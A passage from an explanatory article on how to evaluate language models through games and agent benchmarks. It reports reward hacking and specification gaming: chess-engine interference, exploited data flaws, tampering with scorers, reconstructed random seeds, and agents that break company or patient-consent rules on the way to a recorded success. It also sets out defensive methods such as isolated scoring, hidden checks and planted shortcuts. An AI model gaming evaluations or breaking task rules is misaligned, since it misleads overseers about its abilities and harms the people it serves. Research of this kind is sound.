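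The 57.1% rate includes runs in which models may not have set out to cheat. Without the warning, their instructions told them to get the best visible score, which could be read as allowing them to use a flaw in the data. The judges also counted solutions that fitted the visible data too closely through ordinary trial and error. The rate after the warning is better evidence that models disregard what the evaluator wants. For measuring skill, however, the model's motive matters little. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on an evaluation by whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that it did.

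The same problem has occurred in chess. Thaman cites a 2025 study by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, which reported that reasoning models, including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, engaged in specification gaming when they played chess as agents. Prasad and colleagues describe the behaviour as interference with the chess engine. A win condition that checks only the recorded result gives a win obtained this way the same credit as one obtained by good play.

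A stronger opponent can make a recorded win less trustworthy. Suppose a model beats a powerful engine honestly in 0.1% of games and wins by interfering with it in another 2%. About 95% of its recorded wins (2 ÷ 2.1) are then false positives, even though it plays honestly in nearly every game.

Other benchmarks report much lower rates than BaitBench. Thaman tested 13 models on multi-step tasks and found rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) found attempts in 38 of 2,912 runs (1.3%) on *OWE-Bench*, a set of 26 long engineering tasks from November 2026. They counted only runs in which the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended work, and they had removed many shortcuts beforehand. BaitBench offered an easy shortcut in every run and used a broader definition. These rates depend on the opportunities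 and definitions as well as on the models, so none is a general rate of cheating.

### Successes that break the rules

An agent may also do the intended task but break the rules on the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on τ-bench and checked how they reached each success. A success counted only if the agent followed the company's policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately and did what it claimed to have done. The agent also had to respect the customer's wishes and answer their questions.

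| Model | Retail, recorded success | Retail, all checks passed | Airline, recorded success | Airline, all checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the type of task. The checks also changed the ranking on the retail tasks, where Mistral had more recorded successes than Kimi but fewer that passed every check.

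GPT-5 did most of these checks, including those on its own runs. Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged successes on the airline tasks by hand and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the flags. False alarms were therefore rare, but the review did not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed, and it may still have missed more in its own runs than in those of other models.

The share of successful runs that break a rule also depends on how strict the rules are. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on a later version of the same benchmark. A common violation was writing to the customer and using a tool in the same message, which doesn't necessarily affect the result. The violations in *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, were more serious. Of 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%)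 broke a rule, and many violations concerned the patient's consent. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, but it broke a rule in 36% of them, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

In chess, the referee rejects an illegal move before it can affect the result. The customer-service software lets an agent break a company rule and then checks mainly the task's final outcome. If following the rules is part of the intended skill, the evaluator has to make the software enforce them or score compliance separately.

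### Trivial players, hidden checks and random seeds

The easiest defence is to score players that obviously lack the skill before testing any model. One player can submit nothing, another can leave the starting files unchanged, and a third can list every possible answer. The random players that ARC Prize ran through its puzzle games serve the same purpose. Cole and colleagues check that a missing or invalid submission gets the lowest score and that an unchanged one gets the expected baseline score. Either check, applied to that WildClawBench task, would have caught the empty summary.

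Hidden checks catch solutions that work only on the examples a player has seen. In OWE-Bench, agents on average scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the ones they could test. Gemini 4 Argon dropped 35 points, and scoring on the visible cases instead would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. Some hidden cases were different by design, so fitting the visible cases too closely doesn't explain the whole drop.

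In games with random events, evaluators can vary the *seed*, the number from which the software generates those events, but they must also keep it secret. In one test that Shao and colleagues built, an agent had to learn by trial and error which option gave the highest reward. Instead, it reconstructed the random events and chose the best option every round, which raised its score from about 0.4 to a perfect 1.0.

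Random seeds do not help if a player can try again until it gets lucky. Shao and colleagues cite a case in which an agent playing NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, removed the fixed seed and benefited from the luckiest results of 311 tries. An evaluator can prevent this by setting the number of games in advance and averaging the scores from all of them.

### Isolated scoring and automated audits

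The scoring program should run where the player cannot reach it. OWE-Bench freezes each submission and scores it in a separate environment with clean copies of the checking code. Some agents tried to tamper with the scoring, but none raised a score that way. Thaman found that restricting access and making similar changes lowered the average rate of shortcuts by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before, so the changes had not made the tasks harder.

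Designers can also have a model look for faults before they release a benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to do this. It maps how the benchmark runs and scores a task, searches for known types of flaw, and tries to build a working exploit to confirm them. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, and its exploits achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving a single task.

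Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the flaws and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but on six of the ten benchmarks BenchJack found new ones that left at least half the tasks vulnerable. Several of these six ran the agent and the scoring program in the same environment, which small repairs cannot change. On the other four, three rounds of repair reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to below 10%, and to zero on two of them. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but a stronger model might. The audit also doesn't measure how often models use these flaws in ordinary tests, because BenchJack was searching for them on purpose.

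When Sediqin and colleagues reran a benchmark's own scoring program on saved submissions, some that had previously passed scored zero. Evaluators should therefore keep the submissions as well as the scores, because some faults become visible only after a test. They can also plant shortcuts whose use the software can detect. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) does this for text games from TextArena, for example by including a solution that the player is not supposed to read. The software records whether the player opens it, so no judge has to interpret the transcript.

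### Whether exploiting a loophole shows skill

Reconstructing a game's random events takes programming ability and a good understanding of the software. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can find security flaws should count this as a success. It is also useful evidence for anyone deciding how closely to supervise the model. But the evaluator in that test wanted to know whether the agent could learn from trial and error, which an agent doesn't need to do if it already knows every outcome.

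Finding such a loophole does not show that a player can play the game well. Players who find loopholes may also play well on average, but that is a guess, and the evaluation was supposed to measure how well they play. Some faults also require no ability to exploit, such as the one that gave full marks to an empty summary.

NIST points out that counting exploits as ordinary wins also penalizes models that keep to the intent of the instructions. A model that ignores a loophole and wins 60% of its games would rank below a weaker model that exploits the loophole to win every game.

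It is harder to decide what score a player should get once the evaluator has discovered the exploit. Cole and colleagues gave zero to the eight attempts that had earned credit. A zero is a reasonable penalty but a poor estimate of skill, since a model that took a shortcut may have been able to do the work without it. Rerunning the task with the shortcut removed gives a better estimate. Thaman records separately whether the result was correct and whether the agent used an exploit, so a reader can see both how capable a model is and how far its scores depend on unintended help.

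## Testing whether the winner understood the game

A player can win without exploiting any loophole and still not understand the game. To test its understanding, evaluators check its reasoning and moves during play, or change the game and see whether it can adapt.

### Checking the steps behind a move

*GAMEBoT*, by Lin and colleagues, tested 17 language models from 2024 or earlier on eight games: Othello, checkers, tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Pong, two-player Snake, Texas hold'em and a negotiation game. Each pair of models played 20 matches of each game and took turns going first.

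Lin and colleagues divided every decision into two or three smaller questions that a program can answer. In Connect Four, the questions are whether the model has a winning move and whether its opponent has one. In Pong, they are which way the ball is moving and where it will be when it reaches the paddle. The model writes its answers in a fixed format before it chooses a move, and code checks them.

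Each model gets an outcome score and a reasoning score for each game. In most games, the outcome score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of matches, so it runs from −1 to 1. In hold'em and negotiation, it is the model's reward as a share of the maximum. The reasoning score is the model's average result on the smaller questions, from 0 to 1.

Across all eight games, the correlation between the 17 models' average outcome and reasoning scores is 0.92, but in hold'em alone it is only 0.32. GPT-4o had the highest average on both, 0.42 for outcomes and 0.52 for reasoning, while a random player averaged −0.40 for outcomes.

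| Model and game | Outcome (−1 to 1) | Reasoning (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, hold'em | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Gemini-Pro, hold'em | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, hold'em | −0.23 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o, Pong | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Pong | 0.12 | 0.97 |

Gemini-Pro won nearly as much at hold'em as GPT-4o, although it rarely answered the questions correctly. Luck is unlikely to explain this. Each model played about 340 matches per game, and scores can only range from −1 to 1, so the margin of error is at most 0.11.

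The two hold'em questions may not have measured what Gemini-Pro did well. One is how often the model's starting hand wins, according to a table in the prompt, and the other is the rank of its best five-card hand. Gemini-Pro got 16% and 4% of these right, but neither concerns betting. Lin and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often folded too early, even when they could have stayed in for free. A player that bets often can take many pots from such opponents without knowing what cards it holds. Gemini-Pro may also have read its cards correctly but failed to write the answers in the required format. Lin and colleagues do not explain the result. An evaluator could investigate by showing the model random cards in place of its real ones, since a model that kept winning would not be using its cards.

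Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the opposite problem in Pong. It tracked the state of the game well but chose its moves badly. It predicted the ball's position correctly 94% of the time, then always tried to put the centre of its paddle there, although the instructions said to hit the ball with the corner. Because the game skips frames, the paddle sometimes could not stop exactly on target, so it moved back and forth and occasionally missed the ball.

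Llama 3.1 70B lost at hold'em because of a few serious mistakes. When it mistook two pair for a full house, it bet heavily and lost all its chips. The reasoning score gives that error the same weight as a harmless one.

### Scoring each chess move

In chess, an evaluator can score every move with a strong engine. The engine rates a position in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn, with positive numbers for an advantage. Kolasani and colleagues convert this rating into a chance of winning, using a formula from the chess site Lichess that simplifies to

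chance of winning = 100% ÷ (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

A move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points counts as a blunder. A drop of 20 to 30 points is a mistake, and a drop of 10 to 20 is an inaccuracy.

Suppose a player is two pawns ahead (+200) and makes a move that leaves it two pawns behind (−200). Its chance of winning falls 35.2 points, from 67.6% to 32.4%, which makes the move a blunder. A player that goes from nine pawns ahead to five also loses four pawns' worth of advantage, but its chance of winning falls only from 96.5% to 86.3%, so the move is an inaccuracy.

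Against the random player in LLM Chess, GPT-4.1 mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves and chose the engine's top move 4.1% of the time. The rates for o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, were 4.2% and 19.5%. This difference in play would not show in a draw or a forfeit.

A weak opponent makes a model's blunder rate look better than it should. A player that is fifteen pawns ahead can give away its queen, worth about nine pawns, and its chance of winning falls only from 99.6% to 90.1%, which is too small a drop to count as even an inaccuracy. Blunder rates are therefore comparable only between models that faced similar opponents. How moves are rated also depends on the engine's settings.

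### Keeping track of the board

A player that makes an illegal move has misjudged either the position or the rules. *ChessBench* (2026), a separate project from chessbenchllm, measures this with a score called *coherence*, which is the share of moves that were legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. The table gives the scores from July 28, 2026, and omits models released since. The last column is the share of moves that would have to be legal to produce each score if games lasted 40 moves and errors were independent.

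| Model | Coherence | Equivalent share of legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 99.3% |
| o3 | 0.716 | 99.2% |

Coherence magnifies small differences, since one illegal move makes the whole game count as a failure. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can finish a game without an error, but a score of 0.716 does not mean that o3 misread the board 28% of the time.

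*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026), a blog post with a summary written by Claude, argues that such errors happen because models lose track of the board. Its main evidence is that giving a Claude Opus model a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because picking a move from a list requires no knowledge of the board, so the list would help whatever had caused the errors. The list also should have brought the share close to 100%, and losing track of the board cannot explain why the model still failed 27% of the time.

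A more direct test is to ask the model to write out the position, as Świechowski and colleagues did. A model that does this correctly has tracked the board, even if it then chooses a poor move.

### Unfamiliar positions and changed rules

A model might follow the rules only in positions like those it has seen. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested this with 1,500 positions of three kinds. The first 500 had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. They made the next 500 by playing ten random moves for each side from the usual starting position, keeping only positions that were not in the database. They made the last 500 by scattering the kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board.

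All the models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, played worse as the positions became less familiar. With little or no reasoning, they did no better than a random player on the scattered boards. They also made many more illegal moves there, although the rules had not changed. Pleiss and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that the models fail to generalize.

Illegal moves may also have increased because the scattered positions could put the player to move in check, which leaves few legal moves. The rules were the same, but they were probably harder to apply. An evaluator could separate this effect from that of unfamiliarity by comparing familiar and unfamiliar positions with the same number of legal moves. Pleiss and colleagues also scored an illegal move as badly as being checkmated, and their random player never made one, so a model that usually found good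 moves could fall to the random player's level through illegal moves alone.

Another way to make a position unfamiliar is to transform the board. Song, Wang and Cao (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, argue that a model that understands a position should judge it the same way after a change that does not matter. An account published on Lichess describes large errors by ChatGPT when the board was rotated by 90 degrees. But this rotation changes the game, because pawns advance in only one direction. Exchanging the colours and turning the board around is a fairer test because it leaves the game unchanged.

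Evaluators can also change the rules. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a form of chess in which each of eight types of piece follows a hidden rule, such as moving exactly two squares diagonally. The model has to state the rule, and GPT-4o judges whether the statement matches the real one. Knowing ordinary chess doesn't help much. But stating a rule is different from playing by it, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in the trading game *farmers* showed.

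### Judging a game without playing it

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that involved no play. They described 121 board games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe, and asked models and more than 450 people how each game was likely to end. Nobody had played the games beforehand. For 78 of the games, Collins and colleagues could estimate whether perfect play by both sides would lead to a win for one side or a draw.

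The table shows how well each set of predictions matched those results. R² is the share of the variation between games that the predictions account for, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Source of the prediction | R² |
|---|---|
| A conventional search program | 0.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| People | 0.62 |
| Simulated games between random players | 0.39 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.31 |
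| Llama 3.1 70B, answering directly | 0.19 |

Random play is a useful baseline because it uses the rules but no strategy. GPT-4 and Llama did worse than this baseline, so their predictions are no evidence that they had worked out how the rules affect strategy. GPT-5's predictions are good evidence that it had worked this out.

An opponent's mistakes, a forfeit or a lucky draw of cards cannot affect these scores, but the scores do not show whether a model can play well. The results for people also show that a lower score does not necessarily mean a lack of understanding, since a person can learn the rules of a new game perfectly and still misjudge which side the rules favour.

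### Playing with and without the rules

*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could discover a game's rules by playing it. It has 70 new games, each shown as a short string of text. The player knows which keys it can press but not what they do or how to win. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, pressing a key builds a bridge, and standing on a certain symbol makes it three times as long. Many games include a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up its limited steps.

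At least one person beat every game on the first attempt. The best model in the main test, Claude Opus 5, won 50 of the 70 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. Battleday and colleagues then had Gemini play again with a short description of each game's rules and goal, but no strategy advice, and it won 69. In the remaining game, it beat 7 of the 8 levels with the description and 2 without it.

The second test explains most of Gemini's losses. Gemini had lost 52 games without the rules but could win 51 of them once it knew the rules. It could evidently read those 51 games, submit moves and plan well enough, and lacked only the rules. Gemini also almost stopped using the sandbox when it had the rules.

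The comparison is less informative about the 18 games that Gemini won without help. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, DiG-bench does not penalize extra actions, so a player might reach some goals by trial and error within the limits on steps and lives. Its designers asked people to describe how each game worked after they finished, and told models with more elaborate harnesses to do the same. An evaluator could compare those descriptions with the true rules to see which winners had discovered them.

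Newer models need less help. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with the basic harness at maximum reasoning effort.

### Programs that predict the next state

*Schema* is a harness that makes a model's idea of the rules easier to check. The model writes a program that takes the current state and an action and predicts what the player will see next. The harness replays every action so far and reports each wrong prediction. The model corrects the program, then uses it to search for a plan without taking any actions in the real game. While the plan runs, the harness compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch.

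Zeng and colleagues tested each part's contribution with Claude Opus 4.8 on ten long ARC-AGI-3 games. The full system scored 72.9%, compared with 58.8% when the model described the rules in prose instead of code, 62.3% without the replay check and 52.4% without the check during play. In one game without the replay check, the model revised its program to fit the current level, and the program's agreement with earlier observations fell from 97.7% to 65.2%.

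A perfect replay is still poor evidence of understanding. A program could store every observed action and its result in a table and reproduce the whole history without error, yet be unable to predict what an untested action would do. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, makes the same distinction between fitting past observations and predicting new ones correctly. Even a program that is nearly always right can lack an important rule, as Aguilar Martín found with the tiebreak rule.

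Predictions made before the result is known are much stronger evidence. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, GPT-6 Astra used Schema to learn that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it or it reaches ordinary ground. About 25,000 actions later, it entered a different room with an ice maze, added the new layout to its program and planned a route of 38 actions. All 38 results matched its predictions, which a table of past observations could not have produced because the layout was new.

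A model doesn't need such a program to win. Rodionov compared agents that had to maintain one with agents that only had to keep written notes, although all of them could run code. When it only had to keep notes, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort completed all 183 levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The games were public before OpenAI released the model, so they may have been in its training data. Still, a model that writes no program may have worked out the rules. A program is useful because it puts the model's account of the rules in a form that anyone can test.

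### Where process measures go wrong

A model's stated reasoning may have little to do with its move. It could choose a move first and then write a justification, and code that checks the written answers would not detect this. An evaluator can test whether the move depends on the written answers by changing one of them before the model moves. For example, if the model writes that its opponent threatens to win in column 4, the evaluator could change this to column 6. A model that relies on its written reasoning should then block column 6.

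A model can also play well and get a low reasoning score. In a later Connect Four test, DeepSeek-R1 drew 8–8 with o1-preview, but its reasoning score was 0.176 and o1-preview's was 0.854. Lin and colleagues found that R1 kept reconsidering and often left out the answers they had asked for. R1's score therefore mostly measured whether it followed the format.

Asking for the steps can also change how a model plays. Lin and colleagues' prompts ask for answers and also teach strategy. With these prompts, GPT-4o won 18 of 20 tic-tac-toe games and lost 2 against a copy of itself that had to give only a move. The test therefore showed how well GPT-4o could play with guidance rather than alone.

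Some checks are based on a mistaken idea of what good play requires. One Othello question tests whether a model can identify where a player could place a piece between two stable enemy pieces on the edge of the board. No model scored above 0.05 on it, yet GPT-4o, which scored 0.02, had the best results in the game. This skill may matter to experts, but it was not necessary for beating the other models. Judging moves with a chess engine has a similar problem, because the engine evaluates each move on the assumption that the opponent will reply well. It counts a trap that a perfect opponent would avoid as an error, even if the trap is the quickest way to beat the actual opponent.

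Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games*, measured how twelve models revised their plans in three strategy games. They use the term "over-correction risk" for how often a model changes its plan after negative feedback, but some of those changes are sensible. They also report a correlation of −0.95 between exceeding the game's budget and winning. Part of that correlation follows from the rules, since a model that breaks a rule forfeits the match. A better measure in the paper is the share of revisions that turned a loss into a win or removed a rule violation, which was 78.6% for o3-mini and 16.9% for Qwen-Max.

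Finally, developers can train a model for this check. For *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) built KinGPT, a tiny model that learned only from pairs of chess positions and best moves (13.4 million pairs in its strongest version). KinGPT can't explain a move or do anything else with language. On 300 checkmate puzzles that were not in its training data, it found a correct move in 84.6% of positions, compared with 27.9% for ChessGPT, a model about 120 times larger that learned from games, commentary and chess websites.

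Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains high puzzle scores. KinGPT shows that a model can get such a score without broad knowledge of chess. But 99.5% of its moves were legal in positions it had never seen, so the result doesn't show that it learned no rules. Another version, trained on 54,681 positions from ordinary games, made legal moves only 28.3% of the time on the same puzzles. Tang attributes this to the kind of positions in its training data, but that version also trained on about 240 times fewer positions. Testing the strongest version on Pleiss and colleagues' scattered boards would show more clearly how far its knowledge extends.

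### What understanding requires

Some researchers treat success in play as evidence of understanding. A stronger version of that view, which is also defensible, is that understanding a game means nothing more than winning steadily against strong and varied opponents. We accept that a person understands chess if they keep beating good players, without inspecting their brain. Opponents who play in different ways would soon expose a fixed trick, and chess has far too many positions to memorize. Carlini, who plays casually, found that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him, and thought people should be very surprised that a model built to write English could do this. The ChessGPT paper went further and took its model's 71.4% score on one-move checkmates as evidence that the model could comprehend and apply the rules.

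On the other view, a player can win consistently with a method that fails as soon as the game changes. Song and colleagues argue that accurate judgements of ordinary positions don't show whether a model grasps the board's geometry or has memorized common arrangements. The models that fell to the level of random play on scattered boards support this concern, at least for models that use little reasoning.

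The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If "varied opponents" includes opponents in slightly altered games, a player that depends on the usual conditions will lose those games and fail both sides' tests. They still disagree about a player that never meets an altered game. The first side would say the player understands chess because its method works wherever anyone plays chess, while the second would say it doesn't because it would not know what to do if a rule changed.

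A model's failure in a changed game doesn't by itself show that it didn't understand the original. Psychologists have found that chess masters remember ordinary positions far better than random arrangements of pieces, but masters still understand chess. People also need time to adjust to new rules. The relevant comparison is between the model's loss of strength and that of people who played equally well before the change.

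An evaluator could take several players with the same record in the ordinary game and have each play two altered versions. One version has a single new rule, stated clearly in the prompt, and the other changes only the names and symbols of the pieces. The second version is a control, much like the Carrot-Parsnip games without a liar, and shows how much strength a player loses merely because the game looks unfamiliar. If the players also did about equally well under the new rule, steady wins would already provide the information that the second side wants. If some adapted and others did far worse, their equal records would have hidden a real difference.

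The altered games could also provide evidence about a single player. Suppose a player with a flexible grasp of the rules and a player with a narrow method both win 90% of ordinary games, so a win in an ordinary game has a weight of 1. If the flexible player wins 70% of games with a new rule and the narrow one wins 20%, each win under a new rule has a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, and five such wins together have a weight of about 525. The evaluator would need a different rule change each time to keep the wins independent.
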